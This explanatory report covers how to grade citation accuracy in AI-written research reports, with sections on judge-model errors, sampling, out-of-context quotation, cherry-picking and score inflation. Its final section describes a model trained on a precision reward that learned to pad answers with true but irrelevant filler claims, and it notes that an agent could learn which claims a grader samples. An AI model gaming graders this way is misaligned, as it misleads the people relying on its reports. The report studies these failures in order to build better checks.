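It is better to let writers state claims in their own words and attach the supporting quotations, because a report made entirely of quotations would give readers the premises without the conclusion. A rubric item can require the source's exact words only where a small change matters, as with a drug dose.

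### A cent per citation

Machine checks are far cheaper than human ones. The system in *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a research article describes its sources correctly, and costs 1.1 to 1.2 cents per citation. At that price, checking 200 citations would cost about $2.30, less than Niwa and colleagues paid for one human judgement.

The system works in three stages. A model first rewrites the citing sentence, which costs 0.1 cents. It keeps only the part the citation covers, makes "The study" the subject, and joins the points with "and". For example, it might turn "Long waits trouble every hospital, and triage rules cut them, as one clinic found" into "The study finds that a triage rule cut waiting times". The model then reads the whole cited paper and selects up to ten relevant sentences, which costs one cent. Finally, a classifier labels the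 citation as accurate, a minor error or a major error, which costs at most about 0.1 cents.

Most of the effort in checking a claim therefore goes into finding the evidence. An evidence-linked item that requires a locator shifts this work to the writer, who has already read the source.

Better evidence also improved accuracy more than anything else He and colleagues tried. The model found 64% of the passages that human experts had marked when it searched with the rewritten sentence, compared with 50% with the original. Across 18 classifiers, the best macro-F1 score with rewriting was on average 0.10 to 0.12 higher than the best without it. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels.

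Even so, the best automatic score was only 0.69, rising to 0.75 when people supplied both the rewritten sentence and the evidence. Accuracy limits the system's use much more than price does. The test set had 144 citations, so small differences between classifiers mean little. He and colleagues recommend the system as a screen, with experts reading the citations it marks as major errors.

Niwa and colleagues also measured how much seeing the right passage helps a model. They gave six models the same claims with three forms of evidence: the passage that had settled the claim, a longer extract from the same page, or short extracts from up to ten pages. The table shows macro-F1 for four of the models.

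| Model | Deciding passage | One long extract | Up to ten short extracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.770 | 0.701 | 0.700 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.753 | 0.718 | 0.705 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 0.752 | 0.670 | 0.624 |
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 0.691 | 0.569 | 0.458 |

When the models were given the source passage, a small open model did about as well as the two commercial ones. The small models fell behind when they had to find the passage themselves, so a good tool for locating passages makes it possible to use a cheaper grader.

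Extra context can make graders less accurate, though. When the researchers added the user's question and the full answer, the share of claims that LLM-jp-4 labeled as supported rose from 54% to 93%, although the prompt warned that the answer might be wrong. Its macro-F1 fell by half, while the scores of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 fell much less. A weak model that sees the whole report may therefore treat the report as evidence for its own claims.

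### Similar scores, opposite mistakes

A judge model can pass a claim that lacks support or fail one that has it. The usual summary score hides the difference. Let TP be the number of supported claims the judge passes, FP the number of unsupported claims it passes, and FN the number of supported claims it fails. Then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

For a given TP, only the total number of errors matters, so a lenient judge and a strict one can get the same score.

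Leung and colleagues tested eight judge models on a long report about 25 topics, from black holes to beekeeping. They had deliberately introduced errors into about 60% of its claims, such as wrong dates, reversed causes and links to pages on other subjects. The report contained 624 pairs of a claim and a citation. For each pair, the judge decided whether the cited page was relevant and whether it supported the claim, so each judge made 1,248 decisions. To set the correct answers, six models had proposed labels and a person had reviewed them all.

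Only 18.4% of the pairs passed the support test, so many of the unaltered claims probably lacked support as well. The eight judges' F1 scores on this test ranged from 0.649 to 0.750, and their confidence intervals all overlapped. Claude Opus 4.6, the most expensive judge, cost 49 times as much as the cheapest at June 2026 prices. It scored highest on support, but GPT-5-mini scored highest on relevance at about twice the lowest price.

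The judges' errors differed much more than their scores. GPT-5.4-mini wrongly failed 18% of the supported claims, while GPT-OSS-120B wrongly failed 47%. The paper shows false-pass rates only in a chart, but for these two judges they can be calculated from the published figures. About 115 pairs had support and 509 did not. GPT-5.4-mini must have wrongly passed about 71 of the 509 unsupported pairs, and GPT-OSS-120B about 12.

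The last row of the table applies these rates to an invented report in which sources support 160 of 200 claims.

| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for support | 0.671 | 0.649 |
| Supported claims wrongly failed | 18% | 47% |
| Unsupported claims wrongly passed | 14% | 2% |
| Supported share the judge would report (true value 80%) | 68% | 43% |

Two judges with almost the same F1 would give the same report very different marks. If a rubric item required 60% support, the report would pass with one judge and fail with the other.

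If people have labelled a sample of similar reports, a grader can correct the total. Let s be the true supported share, f the rate of false failures and p the rate of false passes. The judge will report

m = s(1 − f) + (1 − s)p,

and therefore

s = (m − p) / (1 − f − p).

For GPT-5.4-mini, the corrected share is (0.68 − 0.14) / (1 − 0.18 − 0.14), or about 0.8. The correction doesn't identify which claims the judge got wrong. It also works only if the judge's error rates are the same on other reports, and rates from one report full of planted errors may not apply to ordinary ones.

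The judges caught most of the planted errors, from about 86% of the subtlest kinds to nearly 100% of reversed statements. Leung and colleagues conclude that the judges' main problem was rejecting good citations. The judge in the study of clinical guidelines also appeared somewhat too strict. In the legal citation study, however, the models were too lenient and often accepted the wrong page of the right case. Whether a judge is too strict or too lenient therefore depends on the kind of bad citation, so a grader should test the judge on the kinds that agents produce.

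The wording of the question matters too. All eight judges were too strict about relevance, passing 43% to 72% of the pages when 79% should have passed. The relevance prompt asked, among other things, whether the page gave "supporting information" for the claim. That overlaps with the support test, and judges disagreed about pages that were on topic but contradicted the claim. A relevance item should ask only whether the page covers the same subject.

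### What a pass is worth

Some tools check claims while they write. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a legal question-answering system in which one model drafts an answer and another audits it. The auditor receives the question, the retrieved passages and the draft, but not the first model's reasoning. It splits the draft into claims and labels each one supported, partially supported, unsupported or miscited.

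To test the audit, the researchers drew 148 claims, 37 with each label, and gave them to two people with legal training who didn't know the labels. The two agreed on 88.5% of the claims. The researchers discarded the rest and compared the auditor's judgments with theirs on the remaining 131.

The auditor was fairly good at flagging claims. Of those it labeled anything other than "supported", 80% deserved the flag, and it flagged 88% of the claims in the sample that deserved one. But its exact label matched the one people chose only 45.8% of the time, and "miscited" was right for 15 of 35 claims. Qian and colleagues therefore treat the flag as reliable and the label as advice.

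These rates correspond to the following counts.

| | People saw a problem | People saw full support |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor flagged the claim | 77 | 19 |
| Auditor passed the claim | 11 | 24 |

The bottom row is less reassuring than the headline figures, because people found a problem in 11 of the 35 claims that the auditor had passed (31%). The researchers drew equal numbers of claims for each label, so passes made up only about a quarter of the sample. In normal use, most claims may pass, and these errors would then matter more.

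Suppose the auditor passed 160 claims in a long answer and flagged 40. At the same rates, about 32 of the flags would be right and about 50 of the passes would be wrong. The auditor would have caught only 32 of 82 problems, or 39%, instead of 88%. This estimate is rough because it relies on a sample of 35 claims, which is consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 19% to 48%. Still, it shows why a validation study should include many claims that the auditor has passed.

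Qian and colleagues note two more limitations. The people judged the claims as the auditor had split them, so they couldn't notice any it had dropped. They were also collaborators on the project, so their labels may reflect the project's expectations.

### Cheap checks first

A grader can save effort by doing the easiest checks first and leaving only the doubtful claims to people. Software can test links and quotations, and it can check whether each citation points to something the agent retrieved.

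Qian and colleagues used this last test on 185 legal questions, counting an answer as correct only if it reached the right conclusion and every citation matched a retrieved passage. A model with a plain prompt reached the right conclusion 57.3% of the time, but only 38.4% of its answers also passed the citation test. When citations were also checked, the share of correct answers fell from 58.4% to 21.6% for a system built from several cooperating agents, but only from 71.9% to 70.8% for GANDR. The test takes almost no work and removes many bad answers, but it doesn't check whether the cited passages support the claims.

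GANDR accepts a draft if it passes a mechanical check of its format, and attaches the claim audit for the reader. When the researchers tried accepting a draft only if the audit verified at least 95% of its claims, accuracy fell from 70.8% to 48.1%. Nearly every draft failed and went back for rewriting, the rewrites made the answers worse, and 92.7% of runs never produced an acceptable draft. A judge with this error rate should send claims to a person rather than reject reports by itself.

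The number of claims a person must recheck depends on the judge. In the invented report with 40 unsupported claims, GPT-5.4-mini would fail about 64 claims in all, which would take a little over three hours to recheck, and it would miss about six unsupported claims. GPT-OSS-120B would miss only about one, but it would fail about 114 claims, which would take nearly six hours to recheck. A strict judge is safer for screening, as long as people have time to recheck the claims it fails.

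Another option is to run several judges and have people settle the disagreements. The six models that proposed labels for Leung and colleagues disagreed on 115 of the 624 support decisions, so a person would have needed to read only 18% of them. Adding another model to break ties would not have worked well, because even the best of the six matched the person's verdict on only 67% of the disputed decisions.

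The person confirmed all 870 unanimous decisions on relevance and support, which suggests that agreement among six models is a good sign that a verdict is correct. But a reviewer who knows that six models agree may be reluctant to overrule them, and the models may share a weakness. It is therefore worth having someone judge a few of the unanimous cases without seeing the models' verdicts.

A person needs to check the claims that matter most, even if the judges agree. All six models tested by Niwa and colleagues were less accurate on claims that directly answered the user's question than on background details, and the difference was statistically significant for three of them. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 74.6%, but judged only 67.0% of the direct answers correctly, compared with 77.0% of the background details. Background details outnumbered direct answers by about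 five to two, so overall accuracy depended mostly on the claims that mattered less.

*CompareDR*, which compares research reports on the same task, has a judge model that requests a check only if a claim could change its assessment. A second, cheaper model opens the links that the report cites for that claim, then runs a limited search if they don't settle it. It returns what it found and how much of the claim the evidence covers. If the claim remains unresolved, the judge records that and decides with the evidence it has.

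The benchmark's judge chose the same report as people, or agreed on a tie, in 69 of 80 comparisons (86%). This agreement is good evidence that the judge can identify which report people prefer. It doesn't measure how accurate the narrow checks are, because people were choosing between whole reports. Selective checking depends on the judge picking out the claims that matter. It can't show what share of all the report's claims are supported, because the judge doesn't choose claims at random.

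### What a random sample can find

To estimate how many claims lack support without checking them all, a grader needs a random sample. If a share p of the claims is unsupported and the grader makes n independent random checks, the chance of missing every unsupported claim is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With 5% unsupported and 20 checks, this is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. So a clean sample of 20 is weak evidence that the report is sound. For a 95% chance of finding at least one unsupported claim, the chance of missing them all must be no more than 5%, which requires

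n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For 5% unsupported, the answer is 59 checks. The time in the table assumes three minutes per check.

| Unsupported claims | Chance that 20 checks miss all of them | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 299 | 15 hours |
| 5% | 36% | 59 | 3 hours |
| 10% | 12% | 29 | 1.5 hours |
| 20% | 1% | 14 | 40 minutes |

Sampling therefore exposes careless reports well, but it is a poor way to certify that a report is careful. The formula assumes a very long report. In a report with 200 claims, the grader wouldn't check the same claim twice, so each supported claim they find raises the chance that the next one is unsupported. If ten of the 200 claims are unsupported, 51 checks are enough.

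Grader errors further increase the number of checks needed. If the grader recognises only 80% of unsupported claims, a true rate of 5% looks like 4%, and the number needed rises from 59 to 74.

The sample should come from the full list of claims, including those without citations. Twenty claims drawn at random make a better sample than 20 from one paragraph, because errors tend to cluster and that paragraph may be unusually good or bad.

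The grader should draw the sample only after the writer has submitted the final text. If the writer knows which 20 of 200 claims the grader will check, they can find excellent evidence for those and neglect the rest, and the grader would learn nothing about the other 180 from a perfect sample. A predictable rule, such as always checking the first 20 claims, has the same weakness, and an agent in training could learn it without being told. The safest order is to finalize the text, split it into claims, and then have software choose which ones to check. Recording how the software chose them lets others confirm that the grader didn't pick convenient ones.

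A sample will also probably miss any given claim. If a report with 200 claims contains the clinic's false claim that the triage rule caused the shorter waits, a sample of 20 has a 10% chance of including it, and a sample of 59 has about a 30% chance.

The grader should therefore check every decisive claim and sample the rest. Suppose 10 of the 200 claims are decisive and one of them fails, while 2 of 40 claims sampled at random from the other 190 fail. The estimated number of unsupported claims is 1 + 190 × 2/40 = 10.5, or about 5% of the total. The grader should report the failed decisive claim separately.

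## Genuine quotations that mislead

A grader can find every quotation in its source, mark every claim as fully supported, and still pass a report that misleads readers, because neither check covers what the writer left out.

Quoting out of context means copying a source's words exactly but leaving out nearby text that changes their meaning. Cherry-picking means citing the evidence for a claim and omitting the evidence against it, whether the missing evidence is in the same source or another one. The table gives five invented examples of misleading readers about the clinic. Each would pass both checks if the grader saw only the words in the second column.

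| What the writer does | What the report contains | What it leaves out | Where the missing evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a qualifier | "patients waited less than 40 minutes" | The opening words "On most weekdays" | Same sentence |
| Presents a reported view as the source's own | "the rule has solved our waiting problem" | These are the director's words, and the source disputes them | Same paragraph |
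| Omits a subgroup | "Readmissions were unchanged overall" | The rise from 6% to 8% among patients over 75 | Next sentence |
| Chooses a favourable source | The fall from 50 to 35 minutes at this clinic | Five other clinics that tried the rule and saw no change | Other documents |
| Arranges true statements to suggest a cause | "The rule began in March 2024. The median waiting time then fell." | The two physicians the clinic hired in the same period | Elsewhere in the source |

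The last column matters most because it determines which checks can work. A grader who reads one more sentence of the source will find the rise among patients over 75, a case Dey and Collomosse would label an undercutter. But a grader could read everything the clinic has published without learning about the other five.

A writer who omits the hires can mislead readers and still improve the score. The original clinic sentence said that the rule "cut" waiting times, a causal claim that was marked unsupported. If the writer describes the rule and the fall in waiting times in separate sentences, the list no longer includes a causal claim. The supported share rises from 4/5 to 4/4, but many readers will still conclude that the rule worked.

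### GopherCite

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early attempt to train a language model to support its answers with quotations. DeepMind built it from Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. Each answer consists of a claim, a document's title and one quotation from that document. While the model is quoting, the software lets it produce only text that occurs in the document, so it can't misquote.

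GopherCite sends the user's question to Google Search and drafts several answers from the top results. A smaller model, called a reward model, scores the drafts, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. The reward model learned from people's comparisons of 33,242 pairs of answers. These raters also recorded whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether its quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. Some versions of GopherCite were also trained by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores.

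On 115 factual questions, raters judged 80% of the best version's answers both plausible and supported, compared with 83.5% for answers and evidence that people had chosen. On 121 questions that needed an explanation, the best version reached 67%. When the system declined to answer the 30% of questions whose answers the reward model scored lowest, its results rose above 90% on the factual questions and above 80% on the explanatory ones.

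Choosing among drafts accounted for much of this success. On the factual questions, the version without reinforcement learning scored 50.4% with its first draft and 80.0% with the best of 64. However, the researchers gave the reward model only the quotation, not the rest of the document, so that it would judge the same material as a user. The selection probably favoured better evidence, but it could also have favoured quotations that were convincing because they stopped just before a qualification, and the scores don't separate the two effects.

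An answer can omit a qualifier even when the quotation it cites includes it. In one published example, a user asks whether microwave ovens destroy nutrients. GopherCite answers no and adds that microwaving "might actually promote nutrient retention". The quotation limits this benefit to "some cases", but the answer does not. Raters marked the answer as supported, although they could see the qualifier in the quotation.

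GopherCite also presented reported views as facts. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit false answers, raters judged 59.3% of one version's answers plausible and supported. When raters compared the same answers with lists of correct and incorrect ones, only 22.2% were both truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a sentence about the company's slogan. The sentence didn't claim that the slogan was true, but raters accepted it as support. Menick and colleagues point out that requiring a quotation made this error more likely, since few documents state that Red Bull doesn't give people wings.

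They also warn about cherry-picking. A quotation from one study can look convincing to a reader who doesn't know that several other studies failed to replicate the result. The same problem arises when an answer presents one side of an unsettled dispute as fact. A list of approved sources wouldn't solve it, because even good collections contain errors and biases, and no list covers every subject.

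As a remedy, they propose an opponent, a second model that looks for quotations against the claim. The idea comes from research on debate, in which two models argue opposite sides and a person decides between them. An opponent could also help with claims that no short quotation can prove. For example, to support the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher, a writer would have to list every president's occupations. In a debate, the claim would stand if the opponent failed to name an exception. The researchers didn't test the proposal.

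### Quotations taken out of context

In the answers they had timed people checking, Worledge and colleagues examined why some citations supported none of the claims in the sentence citing them. In answers made of quotations, the only cause was a quotation taken out of context. In the other kinds of answer, most of these citations either shared keywords with the sentence without supporting it or were less specific than the sentence.

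One answer about the right to property under the Indian constitution quoted a website: "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right". On the website, these words were the first of two statements in a multiple-choice question, and students had to choose which were correct. The statement is true, but the website didn't assert it there, so the quotation is no evidence for it. A string match would accept the quotation, and so would a judge model given only the quoted words.

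The finding rests on very few cases. Three of 1,383 sampled citations in the quoted answers failed in this way, or about 0.2%. For GPT-4's answers with citations added afterwards, the published percentages work out to five of 193, or 2.6%. Searching for a quotation after writing the sentence may make it easier to pick words that mean something else in the source.

These rates probably understate the problem in research reports. The quotations came from extracts of about 1,000 characters, so the checkers could easily miss a qualification elsewhere on the page. The test for this kind of failure was also lenient, because a citation passed if it supported at least one claim in the sentence. The clinic's quotation about readmissions would pass even if the checkers read the whole source, since readmissions were unchanged overall.

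### True events in a false order

A report can also mislead without shortening any quotation. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a test consisting of false stories made from true events. In the paper's example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and then she goes out with John. The false version moves the outing to before the violence, so that Amy seems to have provoked it.

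The researchers started with 1,303 summaries of television episodes and literary works, each paired with the full text. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, and software shuffled them. The model then wrote a new story one event at a time, as if the events had happened in the shuffled order. In the easiest versions, 80% to 90% of event pairs were in the wrong order, compared with 5% to 15% in the hardest. Two people checked 200 of the false stories and found that almost all changed the meaning while keeping the events intact.

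The table shows how well four methods told true summaries from false ones. Each score is the percent chance that the method rates a random true summary above a random false one, so guessing would score 50.

| Method | Easiest | Hardest | Average over four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactScore, which checks each claim separately | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| AlignScore, which checks each sentence separately | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
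| GPT-4o-mini reading the whole summary | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| DoveScore, which also checks the order of events | 69.1 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

FactScore did no better than guessing, even on stories with most events in the wrong order, because each event really happened and a checker that looks at one event at a time finds no error. It scored almost 14 points below the whole-summary judge. Both used GPT-4o-mini, so the gap comes from the method, not the model.

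DoveScore, the researchers' own method, separates events from descriptions that don't depend on time. It checks each statement against the source, then puts the correct events in order twice, once according to the source and once according to the summary. The score is

DoveScore = α × S_E × S_O + (1 − α) × S_D,

where α is the share of statements that describe events, S_E the share of events that are correct, and S_D the share of descriptions that are correct. The order score S_O is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order.

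Suppose another clinic hired two physicians in January, its waits fell in February, and it introduced a triage rule in March. A report mentions the rule, then the hires, then the shorter waits. All three events are correct, so a claim-by-claim score would be 100%. But the report puts the rule before two events that happened earlier, so only one of the three pairs of events is in the right order, and S_O is 1/3. DoveScore is also 1/3 because the text contains no descriptions.

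The method works only if the writer has changed the order of events, though, so it wouldn't help with the original clinic. Waits there did fall after the rule began, so a report that mentions the rule and then the shorter waits has the order right and scores 100%. It still gives a false impression because it leaves out the hires.

Even on its own test, DoveScore was barely better than having the same model read the whole summary. At the hardest level, another model that read whole summaries, Qwen3-32B, did slightly better, scoring 59.2. The stories were also written by a model and had plots, while research reports contain more comparisons and fewer sequences of events. A simpler remedy for reports is to have the grader read each important paragraph as a whole and write down any causal conclusion an ordinary reader would draw. The grader then adds that conclusion to the list of claims, and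 it needs its own evidence. In the clinic example, this would restore the causal claim the writer had removed, and the share of supported claims would fall back to 80%.

### How common the problem is

People often misreport their sources. In *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015), Jergas and Baethge combined 28 studies that checked statements in medical articles against their cited references. About 25% of the statements contained an error, and roughly half of those errors were major. Their 2025 update, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, covered 46 studies and about 32,000 statements, and found an error rate of about 17%, again with roughly half of the errors major. The update found no significant improvement over time, so the lower figure doesn't show that authors have become more careful.

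In this research, a "quotation" is any statement that cites a source, usually in the citing author's own words. The rates therefore include wrong numbers, irrelevant references and exaggerated findings, and don't measure how often an exact quotation loses its context. These errors mean that a rubric item shouldn't treat published articles as a perfect standard, since an agent that copies a claim and its reference from a medical article may also copy the error.

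*Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models write about earlier work less critically than people do. The study took 1,746 papers from three language-technology conferences held in 2025 and removed one sentence with citations at a time. Six models were given the sentences on either side, the section heading and details of the paper, and wrote a replacement that cited the same number of works. A judge model then labelled the original and the replacement as supporting, contrasting with or merely mentioning the cited work.

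Human authors wrote contrasting sentences 19% of the time, compared with 10.7% to 17.2% for the models. When the original sentence was contrasting, the models' versions were also contrasting in only 35% to 51% of cases and became supporting in 12.5% to 31%. Supporting sentences became contrasting in only 4% to 8% of cases. Giving GPT-5.1 live web search made almost no difference, so failure to find the right papers doesn't fully explain the gap.

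The models, however, saw only the surrounding sentences and couldn't know which earlier results the paper disputed, while the human authors knew their own findings. "Contrasting" also covers rival methods and baselines that a paper improves on, so a contrasting citation isn't necessarily evidence against a claim. The labels are also somewhat doubtful. Liu and colleagues report moderate agreement between the judge and three human annotators (κ = 0.60), but in their limitations section they describe the labels as unvalidated against human judgement. All the papers came from one field, and citation habits differ in others.

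Neither line of research shows intent to mislead. An author may misreport a study after reading only its abstract, and a model may write an approving sentence because such sentences are common in its training data. A grader doesn't need to determine intent, because the clinic report misleads a hospital manager whether its writer hid the two new physicians or never noticed them.

### Showing more of the source

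The easiest countermeasure is to show the grader the text around each quotation. Software that has matched a quotation has already located it in the source, so it can also display the sentences on either side. This would reveal the words "On most weekdays", the older patients and probably the multiple-choice question.

The main drawback of including the surrounding sentences is the extra reading time. If a report has 200 quotations of 20 words each, adding a sentence of the same length on each side increases the quoted text from 4,000 words to 12,000. At 250 words a minute, that adds about half an hour, which is small compared with the time it takes to judge the claims.

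Longer extracts also made judge models less accurate in Niwa and colleagues' tests. It is therefore better to ask the judge for two verdicts, one on the quotation alone and one on whether the surrounding text changes it. If the verdicts differ, a person can see which sentence caused the difference.

A fixed window around a quotation can miss relevant context. If the clinic mentions its new physicians ten pages later, in a section on staffing, a window of one sentence on each side won't include that. The grader could search the whole source for other explanations of the shorter waits, but this takes longer and is worthwhile only for important claims. A wider window also won't show context that appears only in sources the report doesn't cite.

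When a source reports someone else's finding, the missing context may be in the original study. For example, a newspaper might accurately repeat a clinic's claim but leave out a warning in the clinic's report. The grader then has to follow the newspaper's reference to that report, and should note in the verdict that the newspaper passage is second-hand.

### Asking for the evidence against a claim

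A rubric item can make the writer responsible for contrary evidence. One possible wording is:

> For each claim about causes or safety, the report quotes the strongest evidence against it, with a locator, or lists the searches that found none.

Under this item, the clinic report would have to mention the two new physicians beside its claim that the rule shortened waits, and the rise among older patients beside its claim about readmissions. Unlike a wider window, the item covers evidence anywhere in the source, as well as evidence from elsewhere, such as the five clinics that saw no change.

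A rubric item that asks for the "strongest" objection can fail because the writer chooses the objection. The report could quote a complaint that nurses needed a week to learn the rule, and leave out the hires. A grader who knows only the report can't tell that a stronger objection exists. The item therefore works best when the rubric's author has already attached the contrary evidence, or when someone else has searched for it.

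The item can also create false balance. A writer who must produce an objection to a well-established claim may give one poor study as much space as a hundred good ones. Allowing writers to report an unsuccessful search instead reduces this risk, but a lazy writer can do that for every claim, so the grader should repeat a few of the searches. Limiting the item to claims about causes and safety keeps the extra text and checking manageable.

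An independent search is the best defence against a one-sided choice of sources. A person or model other than the writer looks for evidence against the claim, much like the opponent that Menick and colleagues proposed. The searcher should begin without the report's reference list, which could steer the search back to the same sources.

An independent search also takes the most work. Reading a single known paper for relevant sentences already accounted for most of the cost of He and colleagues' system, and a search of the wider literature involves many papers. If a person needs half an hour per claim, checking ten decisive claims takes five hours, while checking 200 claims takes 100 hours. An independent search is practical only for the claims that the report's conclusion depends on.

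Even a careful search can miss rare evidence. Suppose 20 studies bear on a claim and two of them contradict it. A searcher who reads five at random will miss both about 55% of the time, because (15 × 14) / (20 × 19) ≈ 0.55. Reading ten lowers the chance to 24%. Searching specifically for failures and exceptions should work better than reading at random, but finding none is still weak evidence that none exist.

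The searcher's quotations need checking too, because a model rewarded for finding objections has an incentive to cut a quotation short, just as the writer does. The grader should check both the searcher's and the writer's quotations against the source for exact wording and context. Someone must then weigh the results, since one large, careful study may deserve more confidence than five small ones.

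### Showing support and contradiction together

Readers can judge mixed evidence more easily if they see both sides at once. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes a display built for this purpose on a system that answers scientific questions from research papers. A reader clicks on a sentence in an answer, chooses one of its atomic claims and sees how many excerpts support or contradict it. Each excerpt opens in the source with the passage highlighted and a short explanation beside it.

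The display searches every paper cited in the answer, not just those attached to the sentence, so it can reveal a contradiction in a source that the answer used for another purpose. It also marks excerpts that rely on someone else's work and, where possible, lets the reader open the relevant passages in the original study. This helps when an excerpt describes someone else's view rather than the source's own.

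Fifteen students with experience of academic literature each used the display for one claim and a program for chatting with papers for another, with ten minutes per claim. They then rewrote each claim from memory to reflect the evidence. A doctoral student who didn't know which tool they had used graded the results. The average grade was 4.00 with the display and 2.87 with the chat program. The claims rewritten after using the display were also more specific and more faithful to the evidence.

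Eight of the rewritten claims included both supporting and contradictory evidence, and six of those came from people using the display. All six had filtered for contradictory evidence or opened a contradictory excerpt. One participant said that with the chat program, "the onus was on me to generate questions from the contradictory perspective". But only seven of the 15 used the filter for contradictions, so many readers will overlook contrary evidence even when it is one click away.

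The study tested the whole display at once, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from placing support and contradiction together. It was also small, with two claims and one grader. The researchers chose questions whose answers drew on an interesting set of papers, which probably gave the display more to show than an ordinary answer would.

The display's main limitation for detecting cherry-picking is that it draws only on the papers the answer cites and the studies those papers cite. If the answer's writer had ignored the five other clinics, the display could show unanimous support for the triage rule. Kambhamettu and colleagues suggest adding a separate search for evidence on all sides of a claim. Their prototype is already too slow for existing answer engines, and the researchers had to find some of the second-hand sources manually. A separate search would add to both the delay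 and the manual work.

### Judges that pick a side

Even when contrary evidence is found, a judge model may not take it into account. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave judges evidence for and against the same claim and allowed four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence, or not enough evidence. Cherry-pick override is the error of choosing "supported" or "refuted" when the correct verdict is "conflicting evidence".

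The main test used 150 claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking collection with a label for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. Four recent models judged the claims using evidence that annotators had already gathered. The share of claims on which they chose a side ranged from 21.3% for Mistral Small 4 to 48.0% for gpt-oss-120b. The models' order changed on a second collection, where the rates ranged from 24% to 38%. The models also often chose a side when the right verdict was "not enough evidence", so the problem isn't specific to conflicting evidence.

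One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wore N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three older models returned "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96, so a rule that sends only low-confidence verdicts to a person would have missed this error. The clinic's readmissions also have a general result and an exception for a vulnerable group.

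The main test's prompt described four situations that call for "conflicting", gave three worked examples and told the judges not to reduce mixed evidence to one side. When Xu replaced it with a prompt that only named the four verdicts, the error rate for the recent models rose to 59–64%. The detailed prompt also produced fewer false reports of conflict. A rubric item should therefore define mixed evidence and give examples, although judges still make many errors even with good instructions.

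Asking the judges to split the claim into parts before giving a verdict reduced errors for three of the four models. Part of the gain was illusory, because the judges also began to label one-sided evidence as conflicting. A stricter filter based on the parts of the claim cut accuracy on one-sided claims from 78% to 39%. Such a filter would catch more cherry-picking but also wrongly flag many sound reports.

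Asking about conflict separately looks more promising. In a new conversation, Xu asked the judges whether the evidence was materially two-sided. For the two models that met the conditions set in advance for this test, the answer was yes on about two-thirds of the claims where they had wrongly chosen a side, but on fewer than 12% of those where they had correctly chosen one. The models could often recognise the conflict but didn't act on it when giving a verdict.

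All these rates depend on AVeriTeC's labels. Its annotators agreed fairly well overall (κ = 0.619), but the collection has no separate agreement figure for conflicting claims, and Xu started but did not finish an independent review of them. Some apparent errors may therefore be reasonable verdicts on mislabelled claims.

A grader can still use the second question as a quick screen. Suppose a judge chooses a side on 140 claims, but the evidence is actually mixed for 40 of them. At the rates Xu found, the question would flag about 27 of the 40 and at most 12 of the other 100. A person would then read at most about 39 claims instead of 140, but the screen would miss about 13 mixed claims.

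## Raising the score without improving the report

A writer can raise the share of supported claims by changing what the report says, without finding better evidence. The table gives four invented examples based on the clinic sentence, in which sources support four of the five claims.

| What the writer does | Supported / all | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the sentence alone | 4/5 | 80% |
| Adds 15 sourced facts about the history of triage | 19/20 | 95% |
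| Drops the claim about what caused the shorter waits | 4/4 | 100% |
| Replaces that claim with a reworded line from the source | 5/5 | 100% |
| Keeps that claim and searches until a newspaper article agrees with it | 5/5 | 100% |

These changes do little to help a hospital manager decide whether to adopt the rule, even if the grader judges every claim correctly. A model can learn to make them during training without planning to.

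### Filler claims

A filler claim is true and easy to support but doesn't help answer the question. Any score that divides supported claims by all claims rewards it. If s of n claims have support, adding k supported fillers changes the score from s/n to (s + k)/(n + k), so five fillers raise the clinic sentence's score from 80% to 90%.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, observed this while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to write long factual answers. Their software split each answer into claims and checked them with web searches. If F of T claims had support, the reward was

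F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW.

The first term measures factual precision, the share of claims that have support. The second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. In the third term, W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. The researchers varied the weights λ and μ, then had GPT-4o compare each trained model's answers with the starting model's. The results are averages over six sets of questions.

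| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points, but the answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the starting model's. Adding a reward for detail improved both factual measures but made the answers even less useful, because the model added true but irrelevant general statements. In an early experiment, the researchers asked who Leon Wildes was. The model answered that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about him, then listed correct facts about immigration law.

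The relevance term brought the share of wins to 54.4% and lowered precision by only 1.6 points compared with the precision-only reward. That is a modest improvement over the starting model, and it depends on GPT-4o's preferences, since no humans checked the answers.

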